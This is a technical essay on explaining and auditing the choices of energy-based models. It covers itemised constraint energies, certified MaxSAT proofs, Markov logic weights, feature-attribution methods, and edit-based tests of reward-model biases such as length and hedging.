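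Retraining a model can invalidate its curve even if its accuracy stays the same. If the new version makes the same choices but with gaps twice as large, a case that had a gap of 2 now has a gap of 4, and the old curve gives it 94% instead of 77%. Energy levels can also shift. In Knopov's first run, a threshold halfway between the average energies of the photographs and the house numbers at epoch 105 would have been −0.232. Ten epochs later, the average photograph had an energy of 0.026, so that threshold would have rejected it as unfamiliar, although accuracy had fallen by only 0.4 points.

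## Why one answer won when the energy is a sum of named constraints

A calibrated confidence tells us how often answers like this one are right, but not why this answer won. Some energies can also explain that, because they are sums of terms that each stand for a rule people understand:

E(y) = Σ wₖ vₖ(y)

Here vₖ(y) is the number of times answer y breaks rule k, and the weight wₖ is the cost of breaking it once.

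### Splitting the gap between two plans

Suppose a nurse has to visit three patients at home. All three prefer the morning, but each morning visit requires a longer trip than the nurse's contract allows. An afternoon visit avoids the long trip but violates the patient's preference. Each violated preference adds 2 to the energy, and each long trip adds 1. Plan A keeps all three visits in the morning, and plan B moves two of them to the afternoon.

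| | Broken preferences | Long trips | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Plan B | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Plan A wins by 2, and we can split this gap by rule:

E(B) − E(A) = 2 × (2 − 0) + 1 × (1 − 3) = 4 − 2 = 2

Preferences contribute 4 in plan A's favour and travel 2 against it. Plan A won despite its long trips because it respects the patients' preferences.

The same sum shows how the result depends on the weights. If each broken preference adds w to the energy, B's energy minus A's is 2w − 2, so the plans tie at w = 1 and B has the lower energy when w is below 1. But B would still not be the best plan, because moving all three visits would give an energy of 3w, which is less than B's 2w + 1 whenever w is below 1.

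As in the offset-and-scale test, adding the same amount to every plan's energy or multiplying both weights by ten does not change the winner. The winner depends on the ratio of the weights, which here makes a broken preference add twice as much energy as a long trip.

The explanation also depends on which plan A is compared with. Preferences decided the comparison with plan B. But suppose plan C keeps the three morning visits and sends the nurse home between two of them, which adds a fourth long trip. Plan A beats C by 1, and the whole difference comes from travel.

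Anyone who has the plans, the rules and the weights can recount the violations and redo the sum. The explanation is therefore an auditable claim, meaning a statement about a model's conclusion that a third party can check from records.

### A learned energy with readable weights

In the 1980s, John Hopfield and David Tank designed energies of this kind by hand for problems such as finding a short round trip through a set of cities. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, learn the weights from solved puzzles instead. Their model, CRAM (Compact Reasoning Associative Memory), gives a completed board the energy

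E = Σ Kᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ Bᵢ(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the value in cell i, Kᵢⱼ is the cost of having those two values in cells i and j, and Bᵢ is the cost of a value on its own. Hopf and colleagues' protein energy has the same form, with preferences in place of costs.

For Sudoku, CRAM starts with every cost at zero and no information about which cells form a row, column or box. Like the protein model, it trains with a pseudo-likelihood, in this case on 1,000 solved puzzles. A penalty pushes unneeded costs to exactly zero. To solve a new puzzle, CRAM keeps the clues fixed, fills the other cells at random and then changes one cell at a time, usually lowering the energy.

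The table compares CRAM with two much larger looped models, which apply the same network layers repeatedly to refine an answer. Maze-Unique consists of 30×30 mazes, each with only one possible route.

| | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique | Training time (Sudoku / maze) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-Based Reasoner | 99.85% | 89.80% | 2.8 hours / 2.0 hours |
| TRMP, the most accurate looped model | 99.87% | 99.23% | 9.0 hours / 7.6 hours |
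| CRAM | 99.996% | 100% | 0.04 seconds / 0.13 seconds |
| CRAM with weights set by hand | 100% | 100% | None |

In every training run on Sudoku, CRAM penalized equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box. Each of the 81 cells is paired with 20 others, which gives 81 × 20 / 2 = 810 pairs. If a board has two 7s in one row, its energy includes a penalty for those two cells, so we can trace a high energy to particular mistakes.

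CRAM's energy levels are also comparable between Sudokus, unlike those of most models in the earlier cases. The energy of a completed board depends only on the board, so a puzzle's clues cannot add an offset. All valid boards have an energy of almost exactly zero. CRAM can therefore stop at the first board whose energy is no higher than that of its highest-energy training solution, plus a small tolerance. In 1,238,358 searches across three trained models, it never stopped at a wrong board, and 51 searches ran out of steps. When the gradient test that Energy-Based Reasoners use stopped a search, the board was wrong 0.21% of the time.

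The maze weights are also readable, but they describe a procedure for solving mazes rather than a definition of a correct route. Each cell is either on (part of the route) or off, and 18 learned costs link neighbouring cells. The search starts with every open cell on. Under the learned costs, each move turns off one cell at a dead end, until only the route is left. In every maze that Hoover and colleagues used for development, the empty board, with every cell turned off that can be, had a lower energy than the correct route. So although CRAM solved every test maze, it would be false to say that a route won because its energy was lowest. The explanation has to include where the search started and how it moved.

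### A warning about easy benchmarks

Hoover and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from these scores, including their own. The same search solves every Sudoku in the test using an energy with a single hand-set weight value, and every maze using one with three values. So a high score shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells.

The limit appears on Maze-Hard, where routes can form loops. Choosing between the two sides of a loop requires knowing the distance to the goal, which energy terms between neighbouring cells cannot represent. CRAM solved none of these mazes. With an added layer of hidden numbers that fall with each step away from the goal, it matched the labelled route in 999 of 1,000. But the researchers knew that distance was the missing quantity and designed the layer to supply it. They consider learning the right hidden quantities an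 open problem for tasks such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

Hidden quantities also make an itemised energy harder to interpret. Anyone who knows Sudoku understands a penalty for "two 7s in one row", but a penalty that depends on a learned internal number is meaningful only if someone has worked out what that number represents.

### Kona and the promise of auditability

Logical Intelligence, whose technical research board Yann LeCun chairs, offers an energy-based model called Kona to industries that require certification and auditability. The company promises on its product page, *Kona 1.0*, that Kona "replaces trust with proof". *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that the company wants Kona to act as a verification layer where failures are unacceptable.

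Logical Intelligence's post *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) gives the technical basis for these claims. It says that the energy of a partly finished plan can show which constraint the plan violates and which step introduced the contradiction. If Kona's energy were a published sum like the nurse's, outsiders could check this. But the post describes a single learned score over a continuous internal representation, and such a score does not necessarily have parts that correspond to rules. The post gives no formula, training method or example of an itemised energy.

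The published test results are for Sudoku. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in a public demonstration, taking an average of 313 milliseconds. A group of language models solved 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%. The company did not let the language models run code, because that would have allowed them to write an ordinary Sudoku solver.

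This is evidence that Kona solves Sudokus far better than those language models did when they had to work in text. The company counted solved puzzles but not how often Kona correctly identified a broken constraint, so the result is not evidence that Kona can be audited. Sudoku is also a poor guide to chip design or energy grids, because one hand-set weight is enough to solve a Sudoku.

In January 2026 the company announced pilot programmes in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors. Its most impressive later results came from another product, Aleph, an agent that writes proofs and code. Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that Aleph solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formally stated competition problems. A computer can check these proofs regardless of which model found them, so Aleph's answers can be audited, but they are not evidence about Kona's energies.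 In a company profile, Logical Intelligence describes Aleph as available and the Kona platform as "forthcoming".

TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises an interview with the company's chief strategy officer, adds that energy-based models give repeatable results and always select the outcome with the lowest energy. Repeatability helps an auditor, who can rerun the model and get the same answer, even when that answer is wrong. The claim about the lowest energy is much stronger. Kona failed on 3.8% of the Sudokus, so on those puzzles either its search did not reach the lowest energy or the grid with the lowest energy was wrong.

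Logical Intelligence does not appear to have published a technical paper on Kona, and no one seems to have tested it independently. The company's claims about auditability might be true, but outsiders cannot yet check them.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Plan A won because its energy was lowest" combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The energies are correct. To check this, we recount the violations and multiply them by the weights.
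- Plan A has a lower energy than the rivals that the system examined. This requires a record of those rivals and their energies.
- No better plan exists. This claim also covers plans that nobody examined.

Three visits with two possible times each give eight combinations, few enough to list, but 60 visits would give about 10^18. A lower bound lets us find the minimum without listing every plan. Every visit breaks at least one rule, and the smallest penalty for breaking a rule is 1, so any plan for three visits has an energy of at least 3. Plan A has an energy of exactly 3, so no plan has lower energy. The bound also covers odd plans such as C, and the same argument works for 60 visits.

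A weaker bound would still be useful. If we could prove only that every plan has an energy of at least 2, we would know that A's energy is within 1 of the lowest possible.

Searching for low energy does not produce such a bound, because finding an answer proves only that the lowest energy is no higher than that answer's. Hoover and colleagues prove that smooth descent on CRAM's energy never raises that energy, but point out that the minimum it reaches need not be a correct solution. For another energy-based method, *A Difference-of-Convex Functions Approach to Energy-Based Iterative Reasoning* guarantees only a local minimum, where no small change to the answer lowers the energy.

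Sudoku is an exception because the lower bound on its energy is obvious. With the hand-set weights, no penalty is negative, so no board can have lower energy than one with energy zero. Most practical problems are like the nurse's, where the rules conflict and the best possible energy isn't known in advance.

### Certified optimisation

Problems like the nurse's are called maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. Some rules must hold, and breaking any of the others adds a penalty. A solver searches for the true-or-false choices with the lowest total penalty. Modern solvers can find an optimal answer to many large problems, but they are complicated programs with bugs. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) cites numerous reports of solvers that returned solutions that broke required rules or wrongly reported an answer as optimal. Such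 errors matter when solvers are used to match kidney donors with patients, for example.

One remedy is proof logging. While the solver works, it writes down a proof that its answer is optimal, and a separate, simpler program checks every step. Users then have to trust the checker but not the solver.

The nurse's problem shows what such a proof contains. Let pᵢ be 1 if the plan breaks patient i's preference and 0 otherwise, and let tᵢ be 1 if that patient's visit requires a long trip. Each visit breaks at least one of the two rules, so pᵢ + tᵢ ≥ 1. The cost is 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) + t₁ + t₂ + t₃. The proof takes four steps:

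1. Record plan A, which costs 3, and assume that a better plan exists. Its cost must be at most 2.
2. Add up the three conditions on the visits: p₁ + t₁ + p₂ + t₂ + p₃ + t₃ ≥ 3.
3. The cost equals this sum plus p₁ + p₂ + p₃, which cannot be negative. The cost must therefore be at least 3.
4. No cost can be at most 2 and at least 3, so no better plan exists.

These conditions are pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between sums of whole-number multiples of variables that are 0 or 1. VeriPB, a widely used proof system for them, permits a small set of steps, such as adding two inequalities or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. When the steps lead to the impossible statement 0 ≥ 1, the checker accepts the recorded answer as optimal.

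Vandesande and colleagues added proof logging to a leading branch-and-bound solver. The solver builds a solution choice by choice and looks for sets of penalties that it cannot avoid entirely, such as the penalty for ignoring a patient's preference and the penalty for the long trip needed to meet it. These sets together give a lower bound on the total penalty, as long as the solver doesn't count the same penalty twice. If the bound is no lower than the total for the best complete solution so far, the solver abandons that line of search. The researchers worked out how to record each of these decisions in VeriPB's format, producing a proof they call "an auditable trail". In most of their tests, logging slowed the solver only slightly, but checking the finished proofs was still a challenge.

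Other work extends the guarantee to more of the process. Solvers often simplify a problem before they start, and if they make an error there, a later proof might not hold for the original problem. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) proves that the simplified problem has the same optimal cost as the original, and checks the proof with a formally verified program. *PBLean* (2026) lets users check VeriPB proofs inside Lean, a general proof assistant. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) applies the method to planning, where the answer is a sequence of actions. Its certificates are meant to work for many planning algorithms, and the time to check one grows at most polynomially with the size of the task and the certificate.

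A proof covers only what it records. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) addresses both parts of an optimality claim (that an answer achieves a value and that nothing does better) and calls certified optimality "competition infrastructure". It also acknowledges that it asserts a symmetry argument without logging it in a form a checker could verify.

Energies like CRAM's suit these methods because they are sums over pairs of cells. According to Hoover and colleagues, earlier researchers learned such energies from solved Sudokus and passed them to an exact solver. For VeriPB, the learned values would have to be whole numbers. Multiplying them all by 1,000 would not change which answer wins, but rounding the results could if two answers had nearly equal energies. The proof would then hold for the rounded energy, and anyone who relied on it would need to know that. For CRAM's mazes, an exact solver would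 find the wrong answer, because the correct route does not have the lowest energy.

### The same total under different rules

Even a correct sum can have more than one correct breakdown. Of the 810 pairs of cells in a Sudoku, 162 share a box and also share a row or column. If both cells in such a pair contain a 5, we can charge the mistake to the box or to the row or column. Here are two ways to divide the 810 pairs among the rules:

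| | Row rule | Column rule | Box rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows and columns first | All 324 pairs in the same row | All 324 pairs in the same column | The other 162 pairs in the same box |
| Boxes first | 243 pairs in the same row but different boxes | 243 pairs in the same column but different boxes | All 324 pairs in the same box |

Both sets of rules cover each pair exactly once, so with equal weights they give every board the same energy. But if a board has two 5s side by side in the top-left box, one set attributes 1 unit of energy to the row rule, and the other attributes it to the box rule. We can't determine which attribution is right by testing the model's choices. Listing the two cells without naming a rule avoids the problem here.

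CRAM's learned costs can also change without affecting any board's energy, for instance if 1 is added to every cost for one pair of cells and subtracted from every cost for another pair. The learned costs are readable because a penalty pushes unneeded ones to zero. Without it, training could produce an energy that solved Sudokus equally well but had thousands of costs with no obvious meaning.

A more serious ambiguity occurs when two lists of rules accept the same solutions but give different energies to everything else. People usually describe Sudoku with 27 rules, one for each row, column and box. Demoen and Garcia de la Banda (2012), in *Redundant Sudoku Rules*, prove that six of them can be redundant. For example, the top three rows also form three boxes. If each row contains every digit once, the three rows contain three 5s. If the left and right boxes contain one 5 each, the third must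 be in the middle box. The same is true of every digit, so the middle box's rule follows from the others.

Suppose the energy counts broken rules, and we swap two different digits in the top row of a solved Sudoku grid. If one digit is in the left box and the other is in the middle box, the swap leaves the row intact but breaks two boxes and two columns, for an energy of 4. A swap between the left and right boxes also has an energy of 4. Dropping the redundant rule for the middle box doesn't change which grids count as solved, but it lowers the energy of the left-middle swap to 3, so that swap now ranks better than the left-right one.

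Redundant rules hardly matter in Sudoku, because a valid grid exists and breaks none of them. In scheduling, every plan may break some rule, so a redundant rule can change which plan wins by adding weight to the rule it repeats. But redundant rules can also make solving faster. Demoen and Garcia de la Banda found that solvers ran about 2,000 times slower with a minimal subset of Sudoku's 27 rules than with all 27. One solution is to let the solver use redundant rules in its search but leave them out of the energy.

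### Weights that depend on one another

*Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) introduced the models of that name, which attach a weight to each logical statement in a set. The energy of a possible state of the world is again a sum of weights times violations, and the Gibbs formula with β = 1 turns it into a probability.

Their example includes the statements "friendless people smoke", with weight 2.3, and "smoking causes cancer", with weight 1.5. A weight is the log-odds between a world where the statement is true and one where it is false, "other things being equal". Since exp(2.3) is about 10, a friendless person seems to be about ten times as likely to smoke as not.

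But other things cannot always stay equal. Suppose Anna has no friends and does not have cancer. If she smokes, the world satisfies the statement about friendless people but violates the one about cancer. The net difference is 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8, so the odds that she smokes are only 2.2 to 1. If we do not know whether she has cancer, the odds are 6.1 to 1. The weight is 2.3 in both cases, but its effect on the odds depends on the other statement and on what we know. Richardson and Domingos recommend learning all the weights together, from data or from the probabilities that the statements should have.

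This also means that a large weight need not be an important reason. Thimm (2014), in *Coherence and Compatibility of Markov Logic Networks*, considers a network that gives a weight of 10 to a statement and another weight of 10 to its opposite. The two cancel, so the statement has a probability of 50%, as it would if the network had no rules. An itemised list would still show two strong reasons, even though they have no combined effect. In another example, a general rule with weight 2 alone would make a fact 88% probable, and a special rule with weight −5 alone would make it 0.7% probable. Together they make it 4.7% probable. Thimm proposes measuring how far the probabilities in the full network differ from those each weight would give alone, which can warn the designer that the rules interfere.

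A weight's effect can also change when the problem grows. For example, a rule might limit how many neighbours each person in a network has. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (2025) shows that a weight that makes this limit very likely to hold in a network of one size may not do so in a larger one. Anyone who reuses learned weights on a bigger problem therefore has to check them again.

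### Checking the weights themselves

An auditor can confirm that plan A has energy 3 and plan B has energy 5 without learning whether a broken preference should count twice as much as a long trip. The energy may also omit a rule. If the law requires a lunch break and the energy has no term for it, a plan without a break will still get a low energy, a correct itemisation and even a valid proof of optimality. The same applies to learned rules. When Hoover and colleagues trained CRAM on very few Sudokus, it settled on many wrong boards, whose low energies would have been just as easy to itemise.

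Sometimes the exact weights matter little. Plan A is the best plan for any preference weight above 1, so a manager who thinks the right weight is between 1.5 and 4 does not need to choose an exact value. Reporting the range of weights for which Plan A is best, along with the itemised gap, is more informative than reporting the gap alone.

When the range of reasonable weights includes the tipping point, a solver can leave the weights out and list the best trade-offs. The nurse has four: no broken preferences and three long trips, one broken preference and two long trips, two broken preferences and one long trip, or three broken preferences and no long trips. No plan can reduce either number in any of these without increasing the other. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) shows how a solver can prove that such a list is complete, with one example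 plan for each trade-off. Someone still has to choose among them, but the choice is visible rather than hidden in a weight.

If a system needs fixed weights, evidence for them has to come from outside the energy. For instance, the manager could show experienced schedulers pairs of plans, with the energies hidden, and ask which plan they would use. If the schedulers regularly prefer plans like B to plans like A, the preference weight is too high or the list of rules is missing something they care about.

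## Why one answer won when the energy comes from an opaque network

Most learned scorers have no terms for specific rules. A reward model, or a reranker such as EORM, outputs one number for a whole text, with no separate part for the arithmetic, the wording or the length.

An energy computed by an opaque network still has an advantage over an explanation in words. If a system returns the candidate with the lowest energy, the energy decides the outcome, and anyone with the network and the candidates can recompute the choice. When a language model answers a question and then explains its answer, the stated reasons may not have influenced the answer.

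"B lost because its energy was higher" therefore correctly describes how the answer was selected, but it doesn't explain why B in particular lost, because the same is true of every losing candidate, whatever the network responds to. Suppose two scorers both give solution A an energy of −3 and solution B an energy of −1, but one responds to an arithmetic error in B and the other to B's greater length. The statement is true for both scorers, but only the first is useful for finding correct solutions. To explain why B lost, we have to find out which differences between A and B produced the energy gap.

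### Splitting a gap along a path

One approach is to divide the gap among the features in which the two answers differ. We imagine changing B gradually into A and add up how much each feature changes the energy on the way:

E(A) − E(B) = ∫ ∇E(γ(t)) · γ′(t) dt

Here γ is a path that starts at B when t = 0 and reaches A when t = 1, and ∇E is the gradient of the energy. The integral has one part for each feature. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes, these parts add up to E(A) − E(B) by the fundamental theorem of line integrals. Every path gives the same total but can divide it differently among the features.

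Suppose a measures how sound a solution's working is, b measures how clearly the solution states its result, and the energy is E(a, b) = −ab. The losing answer is at (0, 0) and the winning one is at (1, 1), so the winner's energy is lower by 1. The slope is −b with respect to a and −a with respect to b. If we change a first, the energy stays the same because b is still 0, so a gets no credit. Changing b afterwards lowers the energy by 1, so b gets all the credit.

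| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|
| Change a first, then b | 0 | −1 |
| Change b first, then a | −1 | 0 |
| Straight line | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Curve with b = a² | −1/3 | −2/3 |

All four rows are correct calculations for the same network and the same two answers. The shares differ because the features interact. Sound working lowers the energy only if the solution also states its result. If the energy were a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, every path would give the same shares. Neural networks are useful largely because they can represent interactions, so they usually have this problem.

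### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, propose always using the straight line. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i the share

(Aᵢ − Bᵢ) × ∫ ∂E/∂yᵢ (B + t(A − B)) dt

with t running from 0 to 1. They usually start from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, but to explain a gap we can start from the losing answer. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric features alike. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the features have equal values at the start and equal values at the end, they get equal shares.

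Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing costs among participants, instead average each feature's share over every order in which the features could change. For −ab, averaging over the two orders gives each feature −1/2, the same as the straight line does. The two methods can disagree, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, as they change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On the straight line x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each number half, because whichever changes second produces the whole increase. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

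Averages like these also satisfy the other properties that Sundararajan and colleagues require of an attribution, so *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) states the general result for weighted averages of path methods, not just for single paths. Choosing Shapley values doesn't single out one attribution either, because *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several versions that treat the model and its training data differently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the choice of path or baseline determines which features an attribution highlights.

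Text adds a practical difficulty because the shares depend on the network's slopes at points nobody trained it to score. A point halfway between the numerical encodings of two solutions usually corresponds to no text, and replacing half of one solution's words with the other's may produce gibberish.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use attributions to guess what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be no better than random guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

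- It is complete, so the shares add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- It is linear, so if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's share depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

The theorem considers one feature of one input, and a small range around the feature's current value. Within that range the output might behave in either of two ways, for example rising or falling as the feature increases. A test looks only at the attributions and decides which behaviour the model has. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range, and that the possible models include all those with either behaviour inside the range and a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Under these assumptions, every test satisfies

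specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the test's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right over all models with the second. A coin toss gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

Suppose there is only one feature, which is 0 in the losing answer and 1 in the winning one, and the energy gap is −2. Completeness then requires the feature's share to be −2. But the energy could be falling, flat or rising near 1, as long as it drops by 2 overall between 0 and 1. So we can't tell from the share whether increasing the feature slightly would lower the energy further.

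The guarantee fails in the worst case, which leaves open whether attributions work for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether small changes to it mattered. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but it was no better than guessing on images.

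One recommendation is to test the model directly by changing the input and running it again. For a model whose output never changes faster than its input, the accompanying formula implies that five runs have a 92% chance of detecting a feature that can move the output by 0.01 within a range of 0.05. Testing ten features at once takes an estimated 20,000 runs.

### Attribution to parts of the network

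In many reward models, the score can be broken down exactly without a path, because it is a weighted sum of the numbers in a final vector and each layer of the network adds its own contribution to that vector. If a model has 32 layers with two parts each, its score splits into 65 contributions (including one from the input encoding) and a constant. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these contributions with the effects of swapping a part's activity between the preferred and the rejected response. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so a large contribution did not indicate a large effect. An early layer can matter mainly through what later layers do with its output, and another part may compensate when one changes.

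Attribution has done better elsewhere. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applied integrated gradients to edits inside two language models, then removed the edits one at a time. The median correlation between attribution and effect was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 for edit size alone. These results don't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because removing an edit entirely is a larger change than the nearby ones the theorem covers. However, the researchers could only establish that the attributions were useful by running the interventions.

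### Why this answer and not that one

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that explaining why P happened rather than Q differs from explaining why P happened. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) discusses his Difference Condition, which requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. If Jane and Frank both wrote excellent essays, Jane's essay helps to explain why she won a prize, but not why she won it rather than Frank. Similarly, if solutions A and B both set up the right equation, the equation can't explain why A beat B, however much it lowered A's energy.

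Listing differences isn't enough. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which formalises the condition in logic, notes that the condition may not fully explain why two outcomes differ. Two written solutions can differ in hundreds of ways, most of which may not affect the energy. To find out which ones do, we can edit one property of an answer and measure the energy gap again.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, tested edited responses on three small reward models. GPT-4o rewrote each preferred response to make it worse in one of 15 respects, such as correctness or verbosity, and each rejected response to make it better. On two sets of short conversations, they found edits on both sides that reversed the preference in 69% and 80% of comparisons. On a set with much longer responses, they found such edits in only 33%.

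One of their examples is a request for information about a phone number's owner. Two of the reward models preferred the response that kept the information private. The first switched its preference after any of five edits, including ones that made the response less assertive or less relevant. The second switched only when the response became less sensitive or less informative. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues consider the second model's preference more trustworthy because it depended less on manner and more on sensitive content. Nobody could have learned this from the original scores, since both models had picked the same winner. But this is a single example, which the researchers chose because it showed the difference well.

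Whether an edit flips a preference also depends on the size of the original energy gap. An edit that moves the energy by 1.9 reverses a gap of 1.5 but not a gap of 2, so the change in the gap is more informative than whether the preference flips.

### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites one property of a text often changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with a property that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. One of these had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

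To correct for this, they have GPT-4o rewrite the text again to restore the original property. The second rewrite starts with a vowel, has no typos and also scores −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. They prove that this method gives correct averages if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and those side effects add to the reward independently of the edited property. The second condition fails, for example, when the energy is −ab. Raising a from 0 to 1 then lowers the energy by 1 if rewriting has also set b to 1, but has no effect if b is still 0. Comparing the two rewrites therefore measures the effect of a in tidied-up text, which may differ from its effect in the original.

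### What edits have shown about length and style

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that the responses people prefer tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn length as a substitute for quality. But longer responses often differ in other ways, so comparing the scores of naturally long and short texts can't isolate the effect of length. When Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than in such comparisons. They suggest the apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact.

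The same difficulty arises in document search. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) examined more than 4,000 cases in which the correct document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. One reranker, ICR, scored the correct document higher in only 31% of cases, or 59% after a calibration step. This is good reason to suspect a length bias, but the documents also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

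Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to exaggerate five properties of responses, with 100 questions for each property. Three people judged each pair. The models they tested preferred the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the version with lists 89.5% of the time. On average across the five properties, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs.

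For lists, the reward models' rankings differed from human judgments on only about 15% of pairs, so the strong effect of formatting mostly matched people's own preferences. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half. An edit can show that a property affects the energy, but deciding whether it should requires a separate standard.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the effect of length can change direction. For each problem in GSM8K, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one of similar length (184) and a long-winded version of the correct one (477). An older reward model did no better than chance at telling correct from wrong when the lengths were similar, but usually scored the correct solution higher when it was long-winded. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove a preference for length,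 more often scored the wrong solution above the long-winded correct one. The long versions came from a single rewrite, so clumsy wording may partly explain why the newer models scored them lower.

A much smaller edit had a large effect on all five models. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models preferred it to a wrong one 22.6% less often on average. The added words don't make the answer any less correct, so the drop comes from the hedging.

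The size of a bias in such tests doesn't determine how much it harms selection. Fein and colleagues also removed a "length direction" from the models' internal representations and had the models choose among 64 solutions to each problem. Within a problem, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

In another test, they edited the question so that the user suggested a wrong answer. Depending on the model, this caused a switch from the right answer to the suggested one in 24% to 63% of cases. Editing a question can also change its energy offset, so tests like this have to compare the energy gap between two answers before and after the edit, not the energy of one answer.

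### Plausible reasons that fail the test

A language model can suggest why a response won, so the properties don't have to be chosen in advance. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such suggestions on three reward models in *RewardExplainer*. If the proposed reason was "gives a concrete example", they added an example to the losing response and removed the one in the winning response. If the reason is correct, the losing response's reward should rise and the winning response's should fall.

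Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's reasons passed both tests. Explainers trained on the results of earlier tests did better, at 38% to 48%, but most of their reasons still failed at least one test. An explanation therefore deserves little trust if it merely sounds right.

A reason can fail these tests and still be right. With the energy −ab, removing a from the winner at (1, 1) raises its energy by 1, but adding a to the loser at (0, 0) changes nothing, so a fails the second test even though the winner depended on it. A reason may also fail because the texts were rewritten poorly. Reporting the two effects separately, along with the texts, is more informative than a single pass or fail.

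### What a record of the descent adds

Energy-Based Transformers and similar models reach their answers by adjusting them step by step to lower the energy, and a developer can save every step. With the network and the saved random numbers, an auditor can replay the run and confirm where it started, which gradients it followed and whether it converged or reached its step limit.

Multiplying each step by the gradient gives every feature a share of the total fall in energy. These shares don't explain why that answer won, because a different random start could reach the same answer with different shares. With large steps, the shares don't add up to the total fall. If E = (y − 1)² and y moves from 2 to 1.5, multiplying the slope of 2 by the step of −0.5 gives −1, but the energy falls by only 0.75.

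Noise can make the shares even stranger. Suppose a run with energy −ab starts at (0, 1) and ends at (1, 1), so only a has changed. If b drifts up to 2 before a rises, then falls back to 1, a gets a share of −2 and b gets +1. The shares would then seem to show b counting against the answer, even though b ended where it began. When only one feature differs between the endpoints, completeness guarantees it the whole gap if the path is monotone, meaning that no feature turns back (*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, 2022), but a descent path need not be monotone.

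The record also tracks the drop in energy from a random start to one answer, not the energy difference between that answer and its rival. Its features may be thousands of internal numbers that nobody can name.

### Claims an auditor can check

The energy gap between two answers is the easiest thing to check. An auditor needs the exact version of the network, the question, both answers and the numerical settings, because the same network can give slightly different results on different hardware. If a rerun again gives energies of −3 for A and −1 for B, within a stated tolerance, the gap is repeatable.

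Others can also check the effect of a specified edit. A developer might report that correcting the total in B's fourth line lowers B's energy by 1.7, while rewording the line without correcting it lowers the energy by 0.1. The report has to include the edited texts, since "correcting the total" could describe many rewrites. The rewording serves as a control, because even harmless changes can affect a score. *reWordBench* (2025) notes that it is hard to keep two versions of a text exactly equivalent, and that making the same change to both responses is a fairer test of whether their ranking is stable.

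From these invented figures, we could say that the wrong total accounts for most of the gap, given everything else in B. But we couldn't say that B lost because of it, since correcting the total only lowers B's energy to −2.7, and A still wins at −3.

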